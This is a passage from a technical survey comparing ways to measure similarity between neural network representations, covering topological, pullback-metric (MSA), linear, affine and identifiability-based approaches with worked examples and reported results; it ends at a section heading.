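Full RTD is also slow. Wang and Hu report that their comparison of convolutional layers would have taken several days with 1,000 images, so they used 500. The lite versions take time roughly proportional to $n^2$, about as long as computing the distances. Wang and Hu ran NTS-E on up to 30,000 images.

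The saving comes from leaving out loops and voids. Suppose one network places 100 inputs evenly around a ring, one unit apart, and another places them in the same order along a straight line with the same spacing. A ring and a line segment are not homeomorphic. But the two trees and the tree for the combined matrix each consist of 99 links of length 1, so RTD-lite is zero in both directions before scaling. SRTD-lite is zero too. Full RTD detects the ring's loop, which never forms on the line.

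## The view that distances and angles along the manifold should count

The topological scores start from straight-line distances between activation vectors, so they change when a network bends a surface without stretching it. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino argue for comparing the stretching and ignoring the bending. They assume the *manifold hypothesis*, that inputs vary in a few continuous ways and so form a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible inputs. A network does its task by stretching this manifold in some places and compressing it in others, which enlarges some differences between inputs and shrinks others. They think that whether the manifold ends up flat or curled in activation space reflects less about the computation.

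### The pullback metric

Suppose $m$ coordinates describe each input, and let $J$ be the Jacobian of the map from these coordinates to the activation vector. A small change $v$ in the coordinates moves the activation vector by approximately $Jv$. The squared length of that movement is

$$\|Jv\|^2 = (Jv)^\top (Jv) = v^\top J^\top J\, v = v^\top G\, v, \qquad G = J^\top J.$$

The matrix $G$ is the *pullback metric*. It is $m \times m$ however many neurons the layer has, and it generally varies with the input. Each diagonal entry is the squared speed at which the activations move as one coordinate changes. An off-diagonal entry is zero if changing the two corresponding coordinates moves the activations in perpendicular directions. Adding up $\sqrt{v^\top G v}$ over small steps $v$ gives the length of a path along the manifold, and the shortest path between two inputs is a *geodesic*.

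For example, suppose one network places inputs with coordinates $(p_1, p_2)$ on a flat sheet, at $(p_1, p_2, 0)$. Another wraps the sheet around a cylinder, at $(\cos p_1, \sin p_1, p_2)$. Their Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{flat}} = \begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\0&0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{cylinder}} = \begin{bmatrix}-\sin p_1&0\\\cos p_1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Both give $G = I$, because $\sin^2 p_1 + \cos^2 p_1 = 1$. Rotating the activations by an orthogonal matrix $Q$ doesn't change $G$ either, since $(QJ)^\top QJ = J^\top J$.

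### How learning warps the manifold

Two studies of small networks support the claim that stretching reflects the task. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, trained a network with three hidden neurons to give one label to half the angles on a circle and another label to the rest. Because the input has a single coordinate, $G$ is one number at each angle. After training, it was largest near the two boundaries between the classes, where a small change in angle must change the label. The untrained network did not show this pattern.

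Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, gave networks two angles as input, so that the inputs formed a torus. The networks had to turn each angle into a 0 or a 1 and combine the two with a logical operation such as XOR or AND. The hidden layer stretched the torus near the boundary for each angle and compressed it elsewhere. The output layer stretched it only where the final answer changed. Networks with one and two hidden layers had different geometries on the XOR task, which accuracy alone would not have revealed because they solved it about equally well. With two hidden layers, the first converted the angles to binary values and the logic was computed later, while a single hidden layer had to do both at once.

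These results show that stretching matters, but they don't show that bending can be ignored. A linear classifier can separate the left half of a flat sheet from the right half, but not after the sheet has been tightly rolled up from one side, because the outer half then surrounds the inner half. The next layer of a network usually begins with a linear map, so bending affects what that layer can easily compute. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino themselves describe the relationship between intrinsic geometry and a network's outputs as an open question.

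### Metric similarity analysis

To compare two networks at one input, we can ask how much further one moves than the other for the same small change. If their pullback metrics are $G$ and $G'$, the ratio of the squared movements is $v^\top G v / v^\top G' v$. Its largest and smallest values over all directions $v$ are the largest and smallest *generalised eigenvalues*, the numbers $\lambda$ that solve $Gv = \lambda G'v$ for some nonzero $v$. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino define the *spectral ratio* distance as

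$$d_{\text{SR}}(G, G') = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\max}}}.$$

Let $G = I$ and $G' = \text{diag}(1, 4)$. Both networks respond equally to a change in the first coordinate, but the network with metric $G'$ responds twice as strongly to a change in the second. The generalised eigenvalues are 1 and 1/4, so the distance is $1 - \sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$.

*Metric similarity analysis* (MSA) averages this distance over the input manifold $\mathcal M$:

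$$d_{\text{MSA}} = \frac{1}{\text{Vol}(\mathcal M)} \int_{\mathcal M} d_{\text{SR}}\big(G(p), G'(p)\big)\, d\text{vol}(p).$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. It doesn't depend on the input coordinates, because $\lambda$ compares two movements caused by the same change. Measuring an angle in degrees rather than radians changes both $G$ and $G'$ but leaves every $\lambda$ the same.

MSA is stricter than a topological comparison and more permissive than one that ignores only rotations. A smooth map of activation space with Jacobian $H$ turns $G$ into $J^\top H^\top H J$, which generally changes the score. For example, doubling one neuron's output on the flat sheet turns $G$ into $\text{diag}(1,4)$ and gives a distance of 0.5, although CCA would ignore the change. In a nonlinear example from Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, a map lifts a plane onto a bowl-shaped surface. If the map sends $(x_1, x_2)$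 to $(x_1, x_2, -x_1^2 - x_2^2)$, the spectral ratio distance from the flat plane is 0 at the centre and $1 - 1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.55$ one unit away from the centre. The plane and the bowl are homeomorphic, but flattening the bowl requires stretching it.

### Scale and overlap

MSA also ignores some differences in intrinsic geometry. Multiplying $G$ by a positive number multiplies every $\lambda$ by that number, and the number cancels in the ratio. Because MSA computes the ratio separately at each input, the number can vary from input to input without changing the result.

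Suppose one network represents locations on Earth as points on a globe, and another represents them as points on a Mercator map. The map preserves angles but stretches lengths away from the equator, by a factor of 2 at a latitude of 60°. At each location the stretching is the same in every direction, so the MSA distance between the two networks is zero if we leave out the poles. But the globe is curved, the map is flat, and distances along them differ.

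On a one-dimensional manifold there is only one eigenvalue, so $\lambda_{\min} = \lambda_{\max}$ and every pair of networks has distance zero. MSA would therefore not distinguish Pellegrino and Chadwick's trained and untrained networks, even though the change in stretching was their main finding. In two dimensions, MSA can detect stretching across a class boundary unless the network stretches the manifold equally along the boundary.

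Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino acknowledge the problem in an appendix, saying that MSA is "not insightful for one-dimensional manifolds". They also explain that it is a *pseudodistance*, since two different metrics can be at distance zero. It becomes a true distance if we count all such metrics as the same object. But two metrics are at distance zero whenever they differ only by a scale factor that can vary from input to input, so MSA compares only angles. A curve has no angles to compare, so any two metrics on it are at distance zero and the equivalence is vacuous.

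They suggest that another distance between matrices could replace the spectral ratio. The *affine-invariant* distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i (\ln \lambda_i)^2}$, works in one dimension and would detect the difference between the globe and the map. It would also count multiplying all of a network's activations by 2 as a difference, so researchers who want to ignore overall scale would have to remove it first.

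MSA can also fail to detect that a network has merged inputs. In another appendix, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino show how far intrinsic and extrinsic comparisons can disagree by comparing a flat strip with a strip wound $k$ times around the same cylinder. The MSA distance is zero for every $k$, while a version of Procrustes distance that allows rescaling rises from 0.80 for one turn to 0.998 for ten. But when $k$ is 2 or more, the wound strip overlaps itself, so inputs a full turn apart share an activation vector. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino note the overlap and say that a tight spiral would avoid it. Still, the overlapping strip and the flat strip have different fibres, so a measure invariant to all bijections would distinguish them, while MSA does not. The pullback metric describes the neighbourhood of each input, so it contains no information about whether two distant inputs share an activation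 vector.

### A comparison with CKA

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino also prove a link between MSA and a nonlinear version of CKA, which replaces each inner product with a score that falls from 1 towards 0 as two activation vectors move apart. If the score falls very quickly and the samples are very dense, this CKA depends only on the two pullback metrics. They object that it then fails to distinguish kinds of stretching. When each is compared with a flat sheet, a network that doubles every length and one that doubles lengths in one direction and halves them in the other both have a CKA of 0.8. Their MSA distances from the sheet are 0 and 0.75 respectively.

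This objection is weaker than it seems, because two networks can be equally far from a third without being the same. The affine-invariant distance, which they accept as an option for MSA, also puts the two networks at the same distance from the flat sheet, about 1.96. The example does show that MSA and this kind of CKA treat scale differently.

### Rich and lazy networks

The main test compares *rich* networks, which learn features suited to the task, with *lazy* networks, which stay close to their random starting point. Brandon and colleagues found that the two behave differently on new inputs, so there is a real difference for a similarity measure to detect. When they left a region of the torus out of training, rich networks still gave the right XOR answers there, but lazy ones did not.

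Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino trained networks with 500 hidden neurons to divide a disc into equal slices, one per class. The lazy networks started with weights 100 times larger than those of the rich networks. Procrustes gave near-perfect similarity between rich and lazy networks, but MSA gave low similarity compared with that between different seeds of the same type. Most of the difference MSA found came from inputs near the class boundaries.

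They then varied the type of learning, the number of classes and the random seed. MSA similarity fell in even steps as more of these differed. In their appendix, Procrustes, RSA and nonlinear CKA ranked the pairs in exactly the same order as MSA. MSA's advantage was that its scores were more spread out, which helps a researcher judge one pair but doesn't change the ranking. This supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that MSA captures a structure other methods miss.

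Some of the gap between rich and lazy networks may also exist before training. Small initial weights keep the hidden neurons' responses almost linear and leave the disc nearly flat, while large ones push many neurons near their limits and make the geometry irregular. MSA could therefore separate the two types partly by the size of their initial weights, not only by what they learned.

### Recurrent, state-space and diffusion models

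Pellegrino and Chadwick extended the pullback metric to *recurrent neural networks* (RNNs), whose state changes over time as they receive inputs. They prove that if the inputs form an $m$-dimensional manifold, the states form a manifold of at most $m + 1$ dimensions, with time as the extra dimension. In an RNN that had to use one kind of evidence and ignore another, the manifold gradually compressed the irrelevant kind.

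Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino used this approach to compare RNNs with *state-space models*, which here update their state linearly within each of two blocks and apply a nonlinear function between the blocks. The task was to store two angles through a delay and then reproduce them in order. They compared each model's geometry at different times, and only the RNN's stayed similar throughout the delay. They suggest that the linear updates cannot hold an angle in a fixed state, so the state-space model has to store it in a changing pattern.

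They then treated time as a third coordinate and compared the models with each other. MSA grouped networks of the same type across seeds and separated trained from untrained ones. Under RSA, a trained RNN was equally similar to trained and untrained state-space models. A method that compares only dynamics scored untrained RNNs as most similar to trained state-space models. MSA gave the more plausible pattern, though there is no independent measure of how similar the models' computations are.

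Much of the separation may come from whether an RNN's state keeps changing while it holds a memory. When the RNN settles into a fixed state, the entry of $G$ for time falls to zero. Its spectral ratio distance from any network whose state keeps changing then approaches 1, however similar their representations of the angles are.

Finally, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino applied MSA to Stable Diffusion XL, a *diffusion model* that turns random noise into an image in many small steps, following a text prompt. Since the output is random, they replaced $G$ with the *Fisher information* matrix, which measures how quickly the distribution of images changes as the prompt changes. They blended four prompts to make a two-dimensional manifold and varied *guidance*, a setting that exaggerates the prompt's effect. Similarity to the unguided model changed systematically across five guidance levels. If guidance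 only scaled the effect of every prompt change by the same factor, MSA would show no difference. The result suggests that guidance changes which differences between prompts affect the images most. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino do not test this interpretation, and they present the experiment mainly as a demonstration that MSA works on large models.

### Geodesics and a language model's answers

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that distances along the manifold relate to behaviour. They asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted another curve through the model's average output probabilities and compared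 distances between answers along the two curves.

| Task | Correlation using distances along the activation curve | Correlation using straight-line activation distances |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

High correlations are to be expected if both curves pass through the letters in alphabetical order at fairly even intervals. The distance from A to F, for example, is then about five steps on each curve, so the correlation must be close to 1. Both columns also measure output distances along the curve, which favours measuring activation distances the same way.

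The interventions are stronger evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's activation with points on a path from one answer to another. When the path followed the curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order. When the path was a straight line, probability jumped between non-neighbouring days, and sometimes more of it went to unrelated words than to any one day. This suggests that the model uses the curve rather than merely producing it. But all four tasks have one-dimensional manifolds, so MSA would give any two networks a distance of zero on them.

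### Measuring distance through the decoder

Another approach defines distance by what later layers do with a representation. Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, split a network into an encoder, which produces the activation vector $z$, and a decoder $D$, which maps $z$ to an output. They define the length of a small movement in activation space as the length of the resulting movement in the output. If $J_D$ is the decoder's Jacobian and distance between outputs is Euclidean, the metric is $J_D^\top J_D$.

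Suppose a diffeomorphism $T$ maps one network's activations to another's, and the decoders compensate, so that $D_1(z) = D_2(T(z))$. A path in the first network and its image under $T$ produce the same outputs, so they have the same length. Geodesic distances are therefore unchanged by any such map, however much it distorts the activations. This invariance isn't vacuous, because it holds only when the decoders undo the distortion, and a network with a different decoder can have different geodesics.

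Comparing distances along the manifold can still become vacuous in a special case. If two autoencoders both reconstruct their inputs perfectly, every path that stays on the data manifold has the same length in both. The distances then depend only on the data, so they are useful for finding which vectors correspond but can't reveal how the two networks differ.

To match inputs across networks, Yu and colleagues choose some *anchors*, inputs whose matches in the other network they already know. They describe every other input by its distances to the anchors, which lets them compare inputs across different activation spaces. Finding geodesics takes a lot of computation, so they draw a straight line in activation space from the input to each anchor, decode points along it and add up the distances between successive outputs. In a test on 100 images from each of two collections, a closely related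 straight-line estimate ranked pairs almost exactly as the true geodesics did.

This shortcut is exactly invariant only if $T$ is affine, which is the same invariance CCA has. A nonlinear $T$ generally turns a straight line into a curve, so the calculation uses different paths in the two networks.

They tested it on four pretrained vision models with two kinds of decoder, a classifier and one that learned to tell individual training images apart. In the *retrieval* test, they looked for each image's partner in another model. The score is the average of 1 divided by the partner's rank, so it is 1 if the partner always comes first. In the *stitching* test, they trained a classifier on one model's distances and measured its accuracy on another's. The baseline used the cosine of the angle between activation vectors, with no decoder.

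| Distance to anchors | Retrieval, CIFAR-10 | Retrieval, ImageNet | Stitching, CIFAR-10 | Stitching, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.129 | 0.221 | 0.907 | 0.549 |
| Through a classifier | 0.047 | 0.412 | 0.955 | 0.501 |
| Through an image-identifying decoder | 0.387 | 0.566 | 0.915 | 0.479 |

The image-identifying decoder gave the best retrieval on all five datasets. The classifier gave the best stitching on four, but on ImageNet both decoders gave worse stitching than cosine. The classifier also gave worse retrieval than cosine on three datasets, which makes sense because it gives similar outputs to two photographs of cats and so places them close together. The geometry therefore depends on the decoder, much as usable information depends on the choice of probe. Since the researchers trained these decoders themselves, agreement between two models may come partly from training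 both decoders on the same task.

### What a researcher must know in advance

MSA requires the Jacobian, so the researcher needs the network itself, not just a table of activations. For brain recordings, the researcher would first have to fit a mathematical model to the responses, which usually takes dense sampling. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino concede that RSA and CKA work well even with sparse samples.

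The researcher must also know the input manifold. This is easy when the inputs vary only by two angles but hard for photographs, which vary in many unknown ways. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino suggest studying low-dimensional slices. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, they blended three photographs to make a two-dimensional family of images, and found that the geometry changed gradually from layer to layer. Three other photographs would give a different slice, and two networks might have similar geometry on one slice but not on another.

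MSA estimates are least certain where a network barely responds to changes along some input direction. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino prove a bound on the error in MSA that grows as each network stretches its inputs more unevenly. If both networks stretch one direction by 1 and another by 0.01 at every input, and the fitted Jacobians are off by at most 0.001, the bound allows an error of 0.4 in a score that runs from 0 to 1. The actual error may be much smaller, but Brandon and colleagues found that rich networks do strongly compress irrelevant directions.

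## The view that only linear or stricter maps should be ignored

Metric similarity analysis ignores how a surface bends, but CCA and CKA count bending as a difference. Researchers who defend measures like CCA and CKA agree that a nonlinear change to a representation is usually a real change, but they disagree about whether linear stretching is also a real change.

### The case for ignoring only rotation and uniform scaling

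The usual reason to ignore every invertible linear map is that the next layer can cancel it. Kornblith and colleagues reply that cancelling the map preserves the network's output but not how the network learns.

Suppose a linear layer learns by gradient descent from two uncorrelated neurons with variances 1 and 0.01. Each step multiplies the error in a neuron's weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the neuron's variance. With $\eta = 0.5$, ten steps reduce the first error to 0.1% of its starting value but the second only to 95%. If we multiply the second neuron's activations by 10, its variance becomes 1 and the layer learns both weights equally fast. If training stops after ten steps, the layer trained on the rescaled activations computes a different function from the one trained on the original activations. A rotation has no such effect because it leaves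 the variances along the main directions of variation unchanged.

Kornblith and colleagues also argue that scale is consistent across networks. They plotted CIFAR-10 images along the two directions of greatest variation in a middle layer, and the arrangement looked similar in two networks trained from different seeds. Distances between images depend mostly on these dominant directions, so the distances are similar across networks too. They also seem meaningful, since techniques such as style transfer successfully use a trained network's activations to measure how similar two images are. A measure that is invariant to every invertible linear map discards the information in these distances.

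They therefore accept rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. They can't also allow a separate scale for each neuron, because that would allow every invertible linear map. Any such map is a rotation, then a separate scaling of each axis, then another rotation (counting reflections as rotations).

The argument from learning matters most to researchers who ask how later layers came to use a representation or how easily a new layer could learn from it, and less to those who only want to know what a finished network computes.

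### Turning a group into a distance

Williams and colleagues give a general recipe, *generalised shape metrics*, for turning a chosen group into a distance. The researcher applies a fixed *feature map* $\phi$ to each table, such as subtracting the column means, and then finds the member of the group $\mathcal G$ that best aligns the two results:

$$d(X, Y) = \min_{T \in \mathcal G} \|\phi(X) - \phi(Y)\,T\|.$$

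If $\mathcal G$ contains the permutations, this finds the best one-to-one matching of neurons. If it contains the rotations and reflections, this is the Procrustes distance.

The members of $\mathcal G$ must preserve distances for $d$ to satisfy the *triangle inequality*, which requires the distance from $X$ to $Z$ to be at most the distance from $X$ to $Y$ plus the distance from $Y$ to $Z$. To see why, let $T$ be the best alignment of $Y$ to $X$, and $S$ the best alignment of $Z$ to $Y$. Leaving out $\phi$ for brevity,

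$$d(X,Z) \le \|X - ZST\| \le \|X - YT\| + \|YT - ZST\| = d(X,Y) + d(Y,Z).$$

The first step uses the fact that $ST$ belongs to the group, and the last uses the fact that $T$ preserves distances.

Without the triangle inequality, a clustering algorithm can group two networks with a third even though the two are far from each other. Suppose the average canonical correlation is 0.87 between A and B, 0.87 between B and C, and 0.5 between A and C. Subtracting each correlation from 1 gives distances of 0.13, 0.13 and 0.5, which violate the inequality. Williams and colleagues take the angle whose cosine is the correlation, which gives 30°, 30° and 60° and satisfies the inequality. When they used subtraction on real data, violations involved 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and about 10% of 100,000 sampled pairs of image classifiers.

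Invertible linear maps do not generally preserve distances, so they cannot form $\mathcal G$ directly. Instead, $\phi$ can *whiten* each table, rescaling it to have the same variance in every direction. If an invertible linear map relates two tables, a rotation or reflection relates their whitened versions, so aligning the whitened tables by rotation or reflection ignores the original linear map. Researchers can also whiten partially, which gives a measure between Procrustes and CCA.

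The feature map can be nonlinear too. Earlier we compared a neuron that outputs −2, −1, 1 or 2 with one that outputs the square of that number, and their correlation was zero. If $\phi$ adds the square of every activation as an extra column, the first table gains a column identical to the second neuron, and CCA finds a correlation of 1. The researcher chooses $\phi$ before the comparison and applies it to both networks, so it isn't fitted to a particular pair. But each added column counts as another neuron, and with enough columns relative to the number of inputs, a linear map can match any two tables.

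This freedom may make little difference in practice. Kornblith and colleagues tried a version of CKA that in effect applies a fixed nonlinear feature map, and its results were similar to those of linear CKA in most of their experiments.

Researchers can also restrict the group to suit an architecture. A convolutional layer produces a grid of activations for each of several channels. If the group contains every rotation of these activations, it includes rotations that scramble positions in the grid, so an image and a scrambled copy can count as the same. Williams and colleagues instead allow only rotations that mix channels but not positions.

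### What an affine match guarantees about later tasks

*On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* (2024) compares *language encoders*, functions that turn any string of text into a vector. It defines the distance from $h$ to $g$ as the largest error over all strings $s$ after the best invertible affine map $\psi$:

$$d(h, g) = \inf_{\psi}\, \sup_{s}\, \|h(s) - \psi(g(s))\|.$$

The map transforms only $g$. If we could transform both encoders, we could shrink both towards a single point and make every distance zero.

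The distance depends on the direction of the comparison. Suppose $g$ encodes two bits as $(b_1, b_2)$ and $h$ encodes them as $(b_1, 0)$. Shrinking the second coordinate of $g$ brings it as close to $h$ as we like, so $d(h,g) = 0$. But no map can recover $b_2$ from $h$. The best map always outputs 0.5 for $b_2$, so $d(g,h) = 0.5$.

A small distance limits how much downstream predictions can differ. Suppose a classifier multiplies $h(s)$ by a weight matrix $W$, adds a constant vector and converts the scores to probabilities. Replacing $h(s)$ with $\psi(g(s))$ gives a classifier of the same kind that uses $g$. Its scores differ from the original scores by at most $\|W\|\,d(h,g)$, where $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ stretches a vector, and its probabilities differ by at most a constant times this amount. The bound guarantees that a similar classifier exists, but training on limited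 data might not find it.

The bound is weaker for classifiers with larger weights. A second theorem takes the worst error over every affine transformation of $h$, in order to cover all classifiers at once. But multiplying $h$ by 1,000 multiplies that error by 1,000, so the worst case is infinite unless $d(h,g)$ is exactly zero.

The paper tests the relationship on 25 versions of BERT trained from different seeds, along with two related models. On a sentiment task, Procrustes distance correlated at 0.94 with one measure of how much classifier outputs differed, compared with 0.55 for the affine distance and 0.23 for CKA. But the rank correlations were only 0.10, 0.08 and 0.09, so a few extreme pairs may explain the high figures. The affine distance did better at predicting the largest difference across many random classifiers, with a rank correlation of 0.62.

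### Why equal outputs force a linear match

For one large family of models, two networks with identical outputs must have linearly related representations, as Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed. The family includes many language models and image classifiers. Each model computes a last-layer vector $f(x)$ for an input, stores a vector $g(y)$ for each possible label or next token, and assigns probabilities

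$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}.$$

Choose a reference label $y_0$. Dividing the probability of $y$ by that of $y_0$ cancels the denominator, so

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big).$$

If a second model, $f'$ and $g'$, gives the same probabilities, the right-hand sides must match. Suppose both last layers have $M$ neurons. Pick $M$ other labels and put the differences $g(y) - g(y_0)$ in the columns of a matrix $L$, with $L'$ for the second model. Then $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$, and therefore

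$$f(x) = A f'(x), \qquad A = (L^\top)^{-1} L'^\top.$$

This requires $L$ to be invertible, so there must be at least $M + 1$ labels and their vectors must vary in every direction. The activation vectors must also span the whole space. Together these requirements form the *diversity condition*. It plausibly holds for GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and about a thousand neurons in its last layer. It fails for an image classifier with ten classes and 512 neurons.

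The result gives a principled reason to ignore exactly the invertible linear maps when comparing last layers. It doesn't support ignoring only rotations, because we can multiply $f$ by any invertible matrix and change $g$ to compensate.

### When the outputs are only close

Separately trained networks almost never have identical outputs. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) asked whether models with nearly equal outputs must have representations that are nearly linearly related. They first measured closeness by *KL divergence*, the extra surprise from using one model's probabilities to predict labels drawn from the other's. They proved that this divergence can be arbitrarily small while the representations remain far from linearly related.

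In their construction, each model's activations form one cluster per label, close in direction to that label's vector $g(y)$. The second model has the same clusters in a different arrangement, so different labels are neighbours. Lengthening the label vectors makes both models more certain of the same correct answers without changing their activations. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

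KL divergence misses the difference because it gives little weight to unlikely labels. If one model gives a label a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, this adds only about 0.000007 to the KL divergence. But the log-probabilities, which determine the linear map in the proof, differ by 6.9.

Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined a distance between models based on how much their rescaled log-probabilities differ. Under a slightly stronger diversity condition and some conditions on the variances, a distance of at most $\varepsilon$ guarantees a representational dissimilarity of at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the number of neurons. A bound of 1 or more on their dissimilarity measure is uninformative, so the guarantee is useful only when $\varepsilon < 1/(2M)$. With 1,000 neurons, $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.0005.

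They also trained image classifiers with two-neuron representations on CIFAR-10. In one network the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The networks performed about equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their average canonical correlation was only 0.55. The distance between the networks was about 1.55, far above the maximum of 0.25 for an informative guarantee.

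This shows that equally good models can have different representations, but it is weaker evidence about models with nearly equal outputs. The KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.13, roughly half the loss of 2.30 from guessing uniformly among ten classes. A two-neuron layer also leaves little room for ten clusters, which may make different arrangements more likely. In tests on artificial data, wider networks had more similar outputs and representations.

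The follow-up paper *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler distance between *logits*, the scores $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ before conversion to probabilities. A small enough logit distance guarantees a high average canonical correlation. KL divergence gives a similar guarantee if every probability is at least $\tau$, but the squared logit distance can then be up to $4(\ln\tau)^2/\tau$ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ is at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

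The difference matters when researchers train a student network to imitate a teacher. On CIFAR-100, students trained to match the teacher's probabilities using KL divergence had an average canonical correlation of 0.52 with the teacher, while those trained to match its logits had 0.76. Their accuracies were similar, at 48% and 49%. On a set of bird images, linear probes could recover attributes such as crest colour from the logit-trained students but hardly at all from the KL-trained ones.

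### Earlier layers

The proof covers only the last layer, because nonlinear layers come between earlier representations and the output. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend it by assuming that these later layers distort distances only a little. If two networks have the same outputs, going forward through one network's later layers and back through the other's carries one representation onto the other. If neither step distorts distances much, their combination doesn't either. In a solid region of activation space, a map that preserves all local distances must be rigid, meaning a rotation, reflection or shift. (A thin sheet could also be rolled up.)

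The theorem allows a departure from a rigid match proportional to $\sqrt{2L + L^2}$, where the later layers change small distances by a factor of at most $1 + L$. This quantity is already 0.14 when $L = 0.01$, and it is 1.73 when $L = 1$. The theorem therefore supports ignoring only rigid maps when a network's later layers change small distances unusually little.

Nelson and colleagues also measured how well different maps align real models, giving the average error as a fraction of the representation's diameter. For two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the error was 0.219 with permutations, 0.150 with rigid maps and uniform scaling, and 0.131 with linear maps. For two copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier, the errors were 0.382, 0.206 and 0.175. Rotation removed much more of the error than linear stretching did, which fits Kornblith and colleagues' claim that scale is largely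 consistent across seeds. But a sizeable error remained even with linear maps.

### The same function with different representations

All these arguments use a network's function to decide which differences matter. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) showed that function and representation can be only loosely connected. They described all the optimal solutions of a two-layer linear network, which computes $W_2W_1x$ and has the hidden representation $W_1x$.

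Suppose a network must reproduce two uncorrelated inputs with equal variance. One solution sets both weight matrices to the identity. Another multiplies the first input by 10 in the hidden layer and divides it by 10 afterwards. Both solutions produce the same outputs, and their hidden layers have a CCA similarity of 1 but a CKA of only 0.71.

Ignoring linear maps doesn't solve the problem in general. If the task requires only the first input, one network may discard the second input while another carries it to the hidden layer but doesn't use it in the output. The first network's hidden layer merges input patterns that the other's keeps apart, so even a measure invariant to all bijections would distinguish them. Conversely, two networks can share $W_1$ but compute different functions because their $W_2$ differ.

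Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange a network's hidden activations in the shape of an elephant without changing its outputs on the training data. They also measured how well one network's representation linearly predicts another's. The accuracy of these predictions depended more on which kind of solution each network used than on whether the two computed the same function.

Defenders of rotation-invariant measures can reply that training doesn't choose among these solutions at random. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions with the smallest total squared weights have a hidden representation that is unique up to rotation and reflection. The same holds for solutions that instead minimise the size of the hidden activations and output weights. Within either type, a measure that ignores only rotations and reflections therefore ignores exactly the differences that remain. Representations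 from the two types can still differ by more than a rotation or reflection, unless the inputs are whitened.

Noise in the weights gives a reason to prefer such solutions. In the example with two inputs, the squared weights add up to 4 in the first network and about 102 in the second, so small random changes to the weights increase the second network's expected error about 25 times as much as the first's. Neither noise in the inputs nor a requirement to perform well on new data favours the first network.

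Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern in ReLU networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They changed the hidden layers without changing the outputs, for example by adding neurons that had no effect on the next layer, or by multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by some factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor. The altered networks were generally more sensitive to noise in their weights. Rescaling individual neurons in this way would lower the CKA similarity between the original and altered networks, even though both compute the same function.

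They describe the preference for small weights as a bias of some training methods, not a general principle. A low CKA score is therefore better evidence of a meaningful difference when researchers know that both networks were trained with methods that favour small weights.

### Bent and nonlinearly encoded variables

Suppose one network has a single neuron that encodes the position of a dial as a number $t$ between −1 and 1. A second network has two neurons, and as $t$ increases, their joint activity follows a nearly circular spiral for five turns without repeating a point. Each representation determines the other, but their canonical correlation is only about 0.16, so a linear measure gives almost no indication that they encode the same variable.

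One reply is that the difference matters to the next layer, because a linear classifier cannot separate the two halves of the spiral, just as it could not with the rolled-up sheet. A stronger reply for the last layer is that, under the diversity condition, a nonlinear bend in the representation must change the model's outputs, because no choice of label vectors can compensate for it. Earlier in the network, however, later layers may be able to straighten the spiral, in which case the low score is little evidence of what the whole network can do.

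Defenders can also point out that linear probes recover many concepts from trained networks, although Nielsen and colleagues note that they don't always do so. For the exceptions, a researcher can use a fixed nonlinear feature map. Including the squared activations as features works for the spiral, because their sum is the squared distance from the centre, which changes steadily with $t$. CCA can then recover $t$ almost exactly. But this depends on the tiny gaps between the turns, so a little noise in the activations could hide the match. Other curves may need other feature maps, and choosing one requires a guess about how the network encodes the variable.

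## Whether a learned nonlinear map finds a match or creates one

A researcher can train a flexible network to map one representation onto the other instead of guessing which feature map would straighten a spiral. If both representations are injective, a perfect map exists whatever the two networks have learned, so its existence alone is no evidence that the representations are similar. Researchers disagree about whether a map that is simple, or that also works on new inputs, is evidence of similarity.

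A lookup table can match a trained network's vectors to random serial numbers, but it can't predict the serial number of a new input. A map that predicts the vectors for new inputs must have captured some regularity, but it is hard to tell whether that regularity comes from the networks or from the map.

### An invertible network between copies of BERT

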